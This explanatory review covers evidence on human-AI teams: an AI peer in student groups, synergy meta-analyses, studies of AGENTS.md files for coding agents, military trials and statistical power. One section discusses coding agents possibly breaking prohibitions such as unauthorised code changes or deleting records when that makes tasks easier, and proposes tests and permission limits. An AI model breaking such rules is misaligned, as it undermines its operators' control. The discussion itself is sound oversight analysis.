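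Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In all 16, the researchers named the AI "Clever Lamarr" and told it to behave as a peer and avoid the helpful tone of a chatbot.

The AI talked more than any student in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students in those groups scored about a third lower on a measure of how much they responded to what others had written (0.065 compared with 0.098). They also reported lower status in the group and a weaker sense of belonging, although the result for belonging was borderline significant. The more the AI talked, the less valued the students felt (a correlation of −0.52 across the 16 groups). These effects were present from the start of the discussion, and the researchers found no sign that they grew during it.

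Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also differed in how many people they had. A student with an AI teammate had only one other student to respond to instead of two. That should have given each student more room to talk, but each participated less. Adding groups of two students without an AI would show how much of the effect comes from having one fewer person. The reported results concern communication and feelings, so they don't show whether the groups with an AI made worse decisions.

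The finding complicates the case for information pushing. Crews in the drone simulation did better with an expert pilot who volunteered what they needed when they needed it. A language model with a general instruction to participate may volunteer far more. A better instruction would specify what to share, such as a new fact or an objection nobody has raised, and tell the model to stay silent otherwise. Researchers could test this by giving the model that instruction in half the groups.

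### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers have also studied more broadly whether combining people with AI is worthwhile. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

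The measure of "synergy" in this research is:

*(combination's average score − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation*

This comparison is demanding because the team must beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. If a person alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI alone gets 80%, and the two together get 76%, the team beats the person but has negative synergy. Ju and Aral note that in the same review, human-AI groups outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies.

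Vaccaro and colleagues also found that synergy was positive when people were better than the AI and negative when the AI was better than people. As models improve, the AI will be better at more tasks. On those tasks a person may lower the average score by overruling correct answers. That may still be acceptable if the law or the organisation requires somebody to answer for the decision, but the team should then know how much the requirement lowers the score.

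Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the average is too pessimistic because most of the studies gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the 74 gave participants feedback on the right answers. In their reanalysis, they compared studies with and without feedback, and with and without explanations from the AI. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the work (Max Planck Neuroscience, 2026).

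| What participants received | Results | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first two. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers and learn how reliable the AI is.

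The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, whereas the positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when the researchers controlled, one at a time, for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that the negative average applies everywhere, but it does not establish that feedback would make synergy positive.

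It is also unclear how well the results apply to language models. Herzog told Max Planck Neuroscience that a chatbot could give people personal explanations and feedback, but that they would still need to learn the correct answer from another source because the chatbot may be wrong.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that working with AI raised performance by 16 to 24 percentage points over people or AI working alone, and that people improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself. People who were better at judging what the AI knew gained more from it, though they had no advantage when working alone. The study was observational, so it can't show that this skill caused the larger gains.

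A written agreement about what an agent will do resembles an explanation, because people have to take it on trust until they see the agent at work. If the Max Planck pattern extends to agreements, giving people the terms would help less than letting them practise and see where the agent goes wrong. The drone training experiment fits this idea, since practice with a prompt partner helped crews overcome the pilot's failures and learning about its limits did not.

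### Standing instructions for coding agents

Programmers already write something close to working agreements for their AI agents. More than 60,000 public software projects have an AGENTS.md file, a text file that a coding agent reads when it starts work. It typically explains how to build and test the software and which conventions to follow. Like a working agreement, it applies to many tasks and people can revise it, but it mostly contains instructions for the agent and rarely sets out what the programmers should do in return.

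These files are easy to test because a researcher can delete the file, give the same agent the same task and compare the results, which is impossible with a firefighter who has already seen the mission. The experiments below took this approach. They had no human teammate, so they can show how written instructions change what an agent does, but not whether people benefit from knowing the terms.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had OpenAI's Codex agent recreate 124 small changes in ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell 16.6%. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for model use.) The researchers reviewed 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but did not systematically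 check whether the changes worked.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less familiar ones. They counted a task as solved if the new code passed a set of tests. AI-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, neither a significant change, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which was also not significant, and the cost by up to 19%. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

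The agents cost more to run with a file because they followed its instructions. They ran more tests, searched more files and used more of the project's own tools. Many files contain an overview of the project, as agent developers recommend, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 17 tasks from three projects. The agents worked without instructions, with the full context file, or with reference pages they could consult as needed. Each task ran three times under each condition. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without instructions and 25 of 45 with the full file. Codex passed 30 of 51 runs without instructions and 29 of 51 with the full file.

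| Study | Success | Time or effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Not tested | Median time 28.6% shorter | 16.6% fewer output tokens at the median |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change | More steps per task | Up by about a fifth |
| Khatri | No detectable change | No general change; faster for one agent on one project | No general change in output tokens |

The first two studies disagree about whether instruction files save effort. Khatri suggests that they used different agents, and that tasks of borderline difficulty for one agent may be too easy or too hard for another to show any effect. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its costs rose as well. The size of the tasks may matter more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, while those in the set of 138 averaged about 119 lines and reached nearly 2,000. One study also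 measured cost in tokens and the other in dollars.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Lulla and colleagues speculate that the files save time by describing how a project is organised, so that the agent explores less. Gloaguen and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they measured exploration, and they found that agents explored more with the files.

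Khatri examined tasks that the agents had nearly solved to see whether a missing fact caused the failures. In one, the agent needed to renew a login credential before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Instruction files don't normally cover that choice. If most failures come from such mistakes, a better project description won't prevent them.

The sample was too small to rule out useful effects. Khatri calculates that the design would miss even a 30-point improvement in the success rate 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a ten-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a null result can mean that the average effect is small, that good and bad effects cancel out, or that the experiment could not detect the effect. It recommends using a standing file only if its benefits justify the overhead.

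One instruction in Khatri's study did seem to help. It was a warning in a project's file that running all the tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and the total time dropped by about a quarter. The result comes from five tasks and was not statistically significant, but it is easy to explain, because the warning told the agent something it could otherwise have learned only by running the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project.

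That is reasonable advice for working agreements too. The dispatch agent at the invented base needs the information that the north fence sets off false alarms in high wind, not a statement that fence alarms are important.

Counting passed tests also captures only part of what instruction files are for. A rule such as "do not change the billing code without asking" protects the project even if it never helps the agent finish a task. In an experiment that counts only finished tasks, such a rule would look like a drawback. To assess its value, researchers would have to count unauthorised changes and measure the time people spent finding and undoing them.

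### Advice that nobody has tested on teams

The 24 guidelines in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, rest on a different kind of evidence. The researchers condensed ideas from 15 experts at a workshop and 481 recommendations from 93 papers into 27 guidelines, which ten more experts then evaluated. Each of the ten read about a failure involving an AI assistant, tried to use the guidelines to think of ways to prevent it, and rated how clear and relevant the guidelines were. The researchers discarded one expert's answers because they had become careless, and revised the list to 24.

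Many of the guidelines would fit in a working agreement, such as telling teammates about one's capabilities and limitations, matching the agent's initiative to the way the team works, and correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. The experts found all of them relevant to an assistant for programmers or lawyers, but had doubts about some for an assistant that planned holidays or gave health advice to consumers.

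In the evaluation, experts could understand the guidelines and use them to come up with precautions. No team carried out a task with and without the precautions, so the study doesn't show whether they would work or what drawbacks they would have. Plausible advice can fail such a test. For example, agent developers recommended project overviews, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that these did not help.

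Some of the advice also depends on the task. One workshop participant thought that an agent should "definitely" not modify the user's files. That rule makes sense for an assistant that books travel, but a coding agent usually has to change files to be useful. An agreement would have to specify which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission.

The 24 guidelines are still a reasonable list of things to consider, and designers would have little to go on if they waited for an experiment on each one. The experts worried that explanations might lead people to rely too much on the agent, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information" in a guideline on what to provide for checking the agent's output. The Max Planck reanalysis gives some support to that worry, but it does not show that the new wording avoids the problem.

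### Do agents keep to the rules?

An agreement is of little use if the agent ignores it, but the coding experiments suggest that agents generally follow ordinary instructions. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. That gap may exist partly because projects that mention a tool are also set up for it. But on the same tasks, agents also used more of a project's own tools with the file than without it.

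An agent loses little by following an instruction to use a particular tool. A prohibition may be harder to follow when breaking it would make the task easier to finish, and counts of tool use don't measure whether agents follow such rules. To find out, researchers would have to give agents tasks that a stated rule makes harder to finish, and count how often they break the rule.

Such a test would measure behaviour only in the chosen scenarios. In everyday work, an agent may have less to gain from breaking a rule, or fewer opportunities. A count of deliberate breaches would also leave out honest mistakes. If the dispatch agent decides that a drone returning from patrol is "free" and the operator disagrees, the agent has unintentionally broken the agreement as the operator understood it. An agent could score very well and still misread instructions, forget to report or talk over its teammates.

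Even an agent that rarely breaks a rule is likely to break it at some point if it does enough tasks. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of its tasks, for example, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100 tasks would be about 63%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the rule protects. A team might accept an occasional breach of a code style rule, but it would do better to deny the agent permission to delete customer records than to rely on a written rule against deleting them.

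A new language model may not follow the same working agreement as well as the model it replaces. A team that relaxed its checks because the old model followed the agreement would have reason to restore those checks until it has tested the new one.

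## From the simulator to the field

Most of the teams described so far worked in simulators. Three military programmes came closer to real operations: a 2018 trial in Australia with uncrewed vehicles in the air, at sea and on land, a 2020 experiment in Colorado with armed robots, and a series of events in Las Vegas in 2025 in which serving battle managers worked with AI software. They show what people do with a machine's permissions when the equipment is real or the users are professionals, but none compared one working agreement with another.

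### Seventeen vehicles and one operator

Organisations from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly built an allied version of IMPACT, the control station in the Air Force test of standing roles. In November 2018 they took it to Jervis Bay, in New South Wales, for an event that combined scientific trials, industry demonstrations and exercises with robots already in service, according to Defence Science and Technology Group's *The future of unmanned operations demonstrated at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2018). At the time, several operators usually controlled a single uncrewed vehicle, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay*.

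With Allied IMPACT, one operator managed 17 vehicles at once, six of them real. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes the division of work only in outline. The operator directed the vehicles and answered a commander's questions. The software drew up plays, suggested where to look for threats and explained its plans on request. The paper doesn't specify which actions the software could take without approval.

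The event combined live and simulated trials. In the six live trials, which covered smuggling, protecting a military unit and an attack on a base, a practised operator ran the station while seven experts from four countries watched and rated it. In the seven simulated trials, which lasted an hour each, the experts took the controls themselves and dealt with 35 tasks.

On average, the missions were more than 92% complete. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and 69 seconds to answer the commander, with over 95% accuracy. The experts' situation awareness was high and their workload acceptable, although they dropped some less important tasks. All seven thought the system could speed up responses, and six thought it could reduce the number of operators needed.

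The performance figures probably come from the simulated trials, where the researchers had the experts at the controls and collected performance data. If so, they are weak evidence of how the team coped with real vehicles. The researchers also didn't compare the team with a larger crew or a different division of work, so nobody can tell whether 92% is good. The experts also rated predictability, directability and common ground, which Klein and colleagues had named as requirements for joint activity. Ratings of trust and teamwork varied, and Pongracic and colleagues suspected that the system was immature or that the experts did not yet understand it well.

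### Armed robots at Fort Carson

The US Army's Soldier Operational Experiment was a field exercise with live ammunition. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied 12 soldiers from one platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. Four of them crewed two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. The other eight controlled four robotic vehicles from inside the Bradleys, with an operator and a gunner for each robot. The robots could drive themselves, but only slowly because of safety limits.

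*Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) quotes Brigadier General Coffman, who was in charge, as wanting "very specific rules of what that machine will and will not do". That is close to a definition of a working agreement, but neither Lacdan nor Brewer and colleagues list any such rules.

Trained evaluators scored each robot's crew on seven firing tasks, and a score of 70 or more out of 100 counted as a pass.

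| Crew | Tasks passed | Total score (out of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 | 299 |

The printed total for crew 3 is 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, which fits the printed average. Crew 7 was the least experienced and was slow to find and hit its targets.

Three of the four crews did well, but the scores are weak evidence of how they worked with the robots' autonomy, because the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand even after substantial training. The soldiers also trusted the robots very little. On a scale from 1 to 7 for trustworthiness, operators rated them 1.57 and gunners rated them 3.50.

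The soldiers had good reason for this caution. The robots had no sensor that could tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep, and one sergeant complained to Lacdan that operators couldn't see down steep slopes. Roque (2020) reports that the target-recognition software worked when the vehicle was standing still but not yet when it was moving.

At Fort Carson, soldiers could let the robot drive itself but often chose not to. Under standing roles, the robot would have driven regardless of what its operator thought. That kind of rule helped in the Air Force test, where a competent person played the machine, but with the Fort Carson robots it might have gotten a few vehicles stuck.

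Gunners also thought the self-driving was poor, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect the operators influenced them. If so, one person's bad experience can turn a whole crew against a permission, which an experiment with one human and one machine cannot show.

The researchers also transcribed four of the runs and found that better crews used more words about seeing and hearing. This could support requiring crew members to report what they see, but crews that spot more targets also have more to talk about.

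### The Air Force's decision sprints

The Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) were simulations with professional users but no real vehicles or weapons. DefenseScoop describes a 2026 follow-up as the latest in a series of wargames. At each of the three events in 2025, software teams built tools for one kind of decision, and serving battle managers used them in a fictional conflict.

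The software proposed options and people chose among them. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes the more detailed model behind this division of work, which maps more than 50 decision points and considers the roles of people and machines at each. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps to create the decision, from a human "on the loop", who receives a list that the computer has sorted and ranked and makes "some final decisions". A working agreement would have to specify who makes the remaining final decisions. The commander of the squadron that hosted the events told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision.

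| Event | Decision | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Teams decided about seven times as fast |
| DASH 2 | Which weapon suits a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best software |

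The first row comes from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), which also reports that the software made about as many errors as people did. The battle managers always worked without the tools first and then with them, in similar scenarios. Practice may therefore explain some of the gain, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times as fast.

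The figures for DASH 2 come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In that article, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, warned that not all the options were viable. For example, the software might select an infrared weapon without accounting for cloud cover. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports 30 times as many options as people produced, whereas Claude's figures imply about three times as many.

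More options are useful only if somebody can check them. Two of the software companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem, about three times as long as people took to write their own three options. An agreement for such a team should limit how many options the machine may present, or require it to discard those that fail a basic check, such as one for weather.

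The 97% that Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports for DASH 3 is the figure for the best of the competing software, while the 48% describes the people's options in general. Neither figure is the success rate of people and software deciding together. Organisers announced the effects of weather manually because the simulation couldn't fully include it. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork at DASH 2, but Henley gives no results for either. The sprints are good evidence that software can propose plans very quickly, but they did not test which decisions should go to people and which to software.

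### One rule for a task that changes

The soldiers at Fort Carson accepted some help and refused the rest, and the battle managers kept the final decision. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the 2026 review of 104 studies, describes a more general pattern in which people accept more machine autonomy in routine, predictable phases of work and prefer less when the work is uncertain, can't be undone or requires a difficult trade-off.

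The clearest support comes from one study of responses to cyber incidents, where later actions are more ambiguous and have greater consequences. The review did not grade the quality of its studies, and a preference for control doesn't show that control improves results. But there is some evidence on performance from simulated driving, where a program that switched control between a person and an AI only when one of them was about to break a safety rule did better than either driving alone.

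If the pattern is right, an agreement with one fixed rule per task is a problem because many tasks pass through several phases. At the invented base, the response to a fence alarm starts with routine steps. The agent picks a drone, flies it to the fence and films what is there, and the operator can call the drone back at any point. Next, somebody has to judge whether the figure on the video is an intruder. The last step may be to send armed guards, which could get somebody killed.

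A rule that lets the agent handle fence alarms alone would let it dispatch guards as well as fly the drone without approval. Requiring approval at every step would keep a human check on dispatching guards but slow down the earlier steps. Suppose there are 30 alarms in a night, each approval takes 20 seconds, and only one alarm is real. Approving every drone flight would take ten minutes in total, while approving only the dispatch of guards would take 20 seconds.

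The obvious remedy is to split the task at the point where it becomes hard to reverse. Designers can do this in advance, because whether an action can be undone depends mostly on the action itself. Uncertainty is harder to write into a rule, because it depends on the situation and somebody has to recognise it at the time. Professionals in one study that the review covers wanted the machine to give up control when its confidence was low. That would not help when the machine is confident but wrong, and NASA's thresholds have the same weakness.

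Splitting tasks also makes the agreement longer. IMPACT's three settings for each task were easy to remember, but three settings for each phase of each task might not be. A sensible compromise is to keep one rule for most tasks and add a separate rule for the few irreversible actions.

### The machine and its teammates

The trials also help us judge how far laboratory results carry over. In the Air Force test, a staff member played the machine. People's beliefs about such a teammate affect their behaviour, but not always in the same direction. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams. Some participants thought they were working with autonomous agents, and according to the 2026 review, they saw their teammates more positively and coordinated better. The Air Force participants, by contrast, trusted the supposed machine less.

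A more serious difference is that a person playing a machine rarely fails the way a machine does. No staff member would drive into a deep pool because it looked like a puddle. Such experiments therefore probably overstate how well standing roles would work with early or unreliable equipment. The difference should shrink as machines improve, but a capable language model can still fail in ways a human stand-in would not.

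Many experiments also recruit students or other novices. In a robotics study that the review describes, novices performed better with short explanations from an AI, while experts slowed down when they got more detail. A duty to notify could likewise suit students but irritate and delay professionals. Some laboratory studies avoid this weakness by using professionals, such as the naval officers in the Dutch evaluation and the pilots and dispatchers in NASA's work. Even people who know the job may still need to learn the machine, and one of the experts at Jervis Bay said that operators needed more practice to learn the nuances of the system.

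Laboratory sessions usually last hours, while a real team may work together for months. The review reports that people in simulated rescue missions used the autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it, so short experiments may underestimate how much people will eventually delegate. But familiarity didn't have this effect at Fort Carson, where soldiers were slow to take up the technology over a much longer exercise, because people who practice with a machine that works badly learn to avoid it.

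Short experiments with one version of the software also can't show what happens when the machine changes. The review describes work by Bansal and colleagues in which an update made an AI more accurate but made the team perform worse, because users had learned when the old version failed and the new one failed in different situations. An agreement written for the old version would have gone out of date in the same way.

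### The tasks and the stakes

Researchers write the task list before a session, so they can choose roles that fit it. The simulated Jervis Bay trials had 35 tasks of four types. With the invented times used earlier, standing roles would save time on such a list only if three or fewer tasks didn't fit them, and nobody at a real base can guarantee that.

Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, reports that the designers of a 2026 event changed the rules of engagement while a simulated scenario was running. This is a good way to test whether a division of tasks still works under new rules, but Henley gives no figures on how the teams coped.

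The Air Force operators in the test of standing roles could not edit their agreement, and neither could participants in most other experiments. A real team can usually try to get a bad rule changed. In the first DASH event, battle managers worked with the programmers to improve the tools during the sprint. The Army made changes more slowly with its robots, using soldiers' comments to prepare the next phase. Cory Wallace, an Army major who led work on the robotic vehicles, described the method as "Soldiers talk, we listen, and we fix" in the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*.

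Agreements with fixed terms probably look worse than they would after a few rounds of correction. The review describes a study in which people and an AI often clashed early on, and some teams never got past it. Participants whose teams did settle down stressed that the user had to lead and be able to adapt the AI. In the armed forces, though, operators may not have the authority to change what a machine is allowed to do. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

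The last difference is that mistakes in a laboratory have almost no consequences. In a game that the review discusses, people and an AI often misunderstood each other, but the players stayed calm. The War Zone describes a pilot who, in an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, was convinced that the assistant was dangerous and switched it off before it could help. Participants in a simulator have less reason to refuse a machine's help. An agreement that gives a machine a lot of freedom may therefore perform well in a simulator but make little difference in the field, because people there don't let the machine use that freedom.

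Real danger could also increase the value of an agreement. A pilot who knows exactly what the assistant will never do may be more willing to leave it on. None of the three trials tested this.

### What a simulator does better

Researchers still have good reason to use simulators despite these differences. Two teams in a simulator can face exactly the same mission under different agreements, whereas two days at Jervis Bay will differ in wind, waves and which radios work. The field trials used real equipment but had no comparison that could isolate the effect of the agreements. The Air Force experiment with a human stand-in is more informative about that effect than any of the field trials.

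Simulators also let researchers study failures that would be dangerous or rare in the field. In the drone experiments, they had the pilot fly toward an enemy position while sending false reports, which would be too dangerous to try with a robot carrying a loaded machine gun. When the software in DASH 2 overlooked the clouds, the mistake hurt nobody. If a fault occurs in 1% of missions, six live trials have about a 6% chance of including it, while a simulator can produce it in every session.

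Autonomous Warrior suggests how to combine the two methods. Its researchers used live trials to test whether the system could control real vehicles, and simulated trials to put experts at the controls. A study of working agreements could compare several sets of terms in a simulator, then test the best one or two in the field, where researchers would mainly check whether people used the permissions and whether the software detected the conditions that triggered each rule.

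### How large an effect a small study can find

Field trials are small because vehicles and soldiers are expensive, but many of the laboratory studies are small too. Small samples matter most when researchers report finding no difference.

The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. When each of *n* people tries both conditions, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly:

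*2.8 ÷ √n*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The result is in standard deviations. For two separate groups of *n* people each, the result is larger by a factor of √2. Both formulas slightly underestimate the result for small samples, because researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from few people. The table corrects for this.

| Design | Smallest effect found 80% of the time | Chance of finding an effect of 0.5 | True effects still plausible if the observed difference is zero |
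|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people, both conditions | 1.16 | 23% | −0.84 to 0.84 |
| 12 people, both conditions | 0.89 | 35% | −0.64 to 0.64 |
| 24 people, both conditions | 0.60 | 65% | −0.42 to 0.42 |
| Two groups of 12 | 1.20 | 22% | −0.85 to 0.85 |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval. By a common convention, an effect of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large. A study with eight people can find no difference and still have an interval wide enough to include a large effect.

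The Dutch naval evaluation had eight participants and found no difference in workload or trust. Suppose the change in workload between modes typically varied by 10 points from officer to officer on a 100-point scale. Even if the average change among the eight officers were zero, the true effect could be a rise or fall of about eight points. The study therefore can't show that adaptive automation left workload unchanged. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the 12 pilots who tried NASA's tools in the cockpit and reported no change in workload, awareness or trust.

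The Air Force experiment could detect smaller differences between working agreements than between kinds of teammate. All 24 participants tried both standing roles and case-by-case delegation, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.6 between the two. But only 12 worked with each kind of teammate, so it could reliably detect a difference in team performance between the human and the supposed machine only if that difference was about twice as large.

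The two figures are on slightly different scales. The standard deviation measures how much the change varies from person to person in the paired design, and how much people differ from one another in the two-group design. These standard deviations are equal if people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, because good operators do well under either agreement, the paired design's 0.6 is equivalent to about 0.4 on the two-group scale, which makes its advantage even larger.

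Researchers would need 34 people in a paired design, or 128 split between two groups, to reliably detect an effect size of 0.5. That is feasible in a simulator but very difficult with armed vehicles. The Procter & Gamble and advertising experiments had far more participants, but they did not test working agreements.

Small studies can also mislead when they do find a difference. With eight people, a difference is significant only if it is at least 0.84 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least two-thirds. The 60% gain in efficiency in the Dutch evaluation may be too high for this reason, and a larger experiment with the same system could find a smaller gain without contradicting it.
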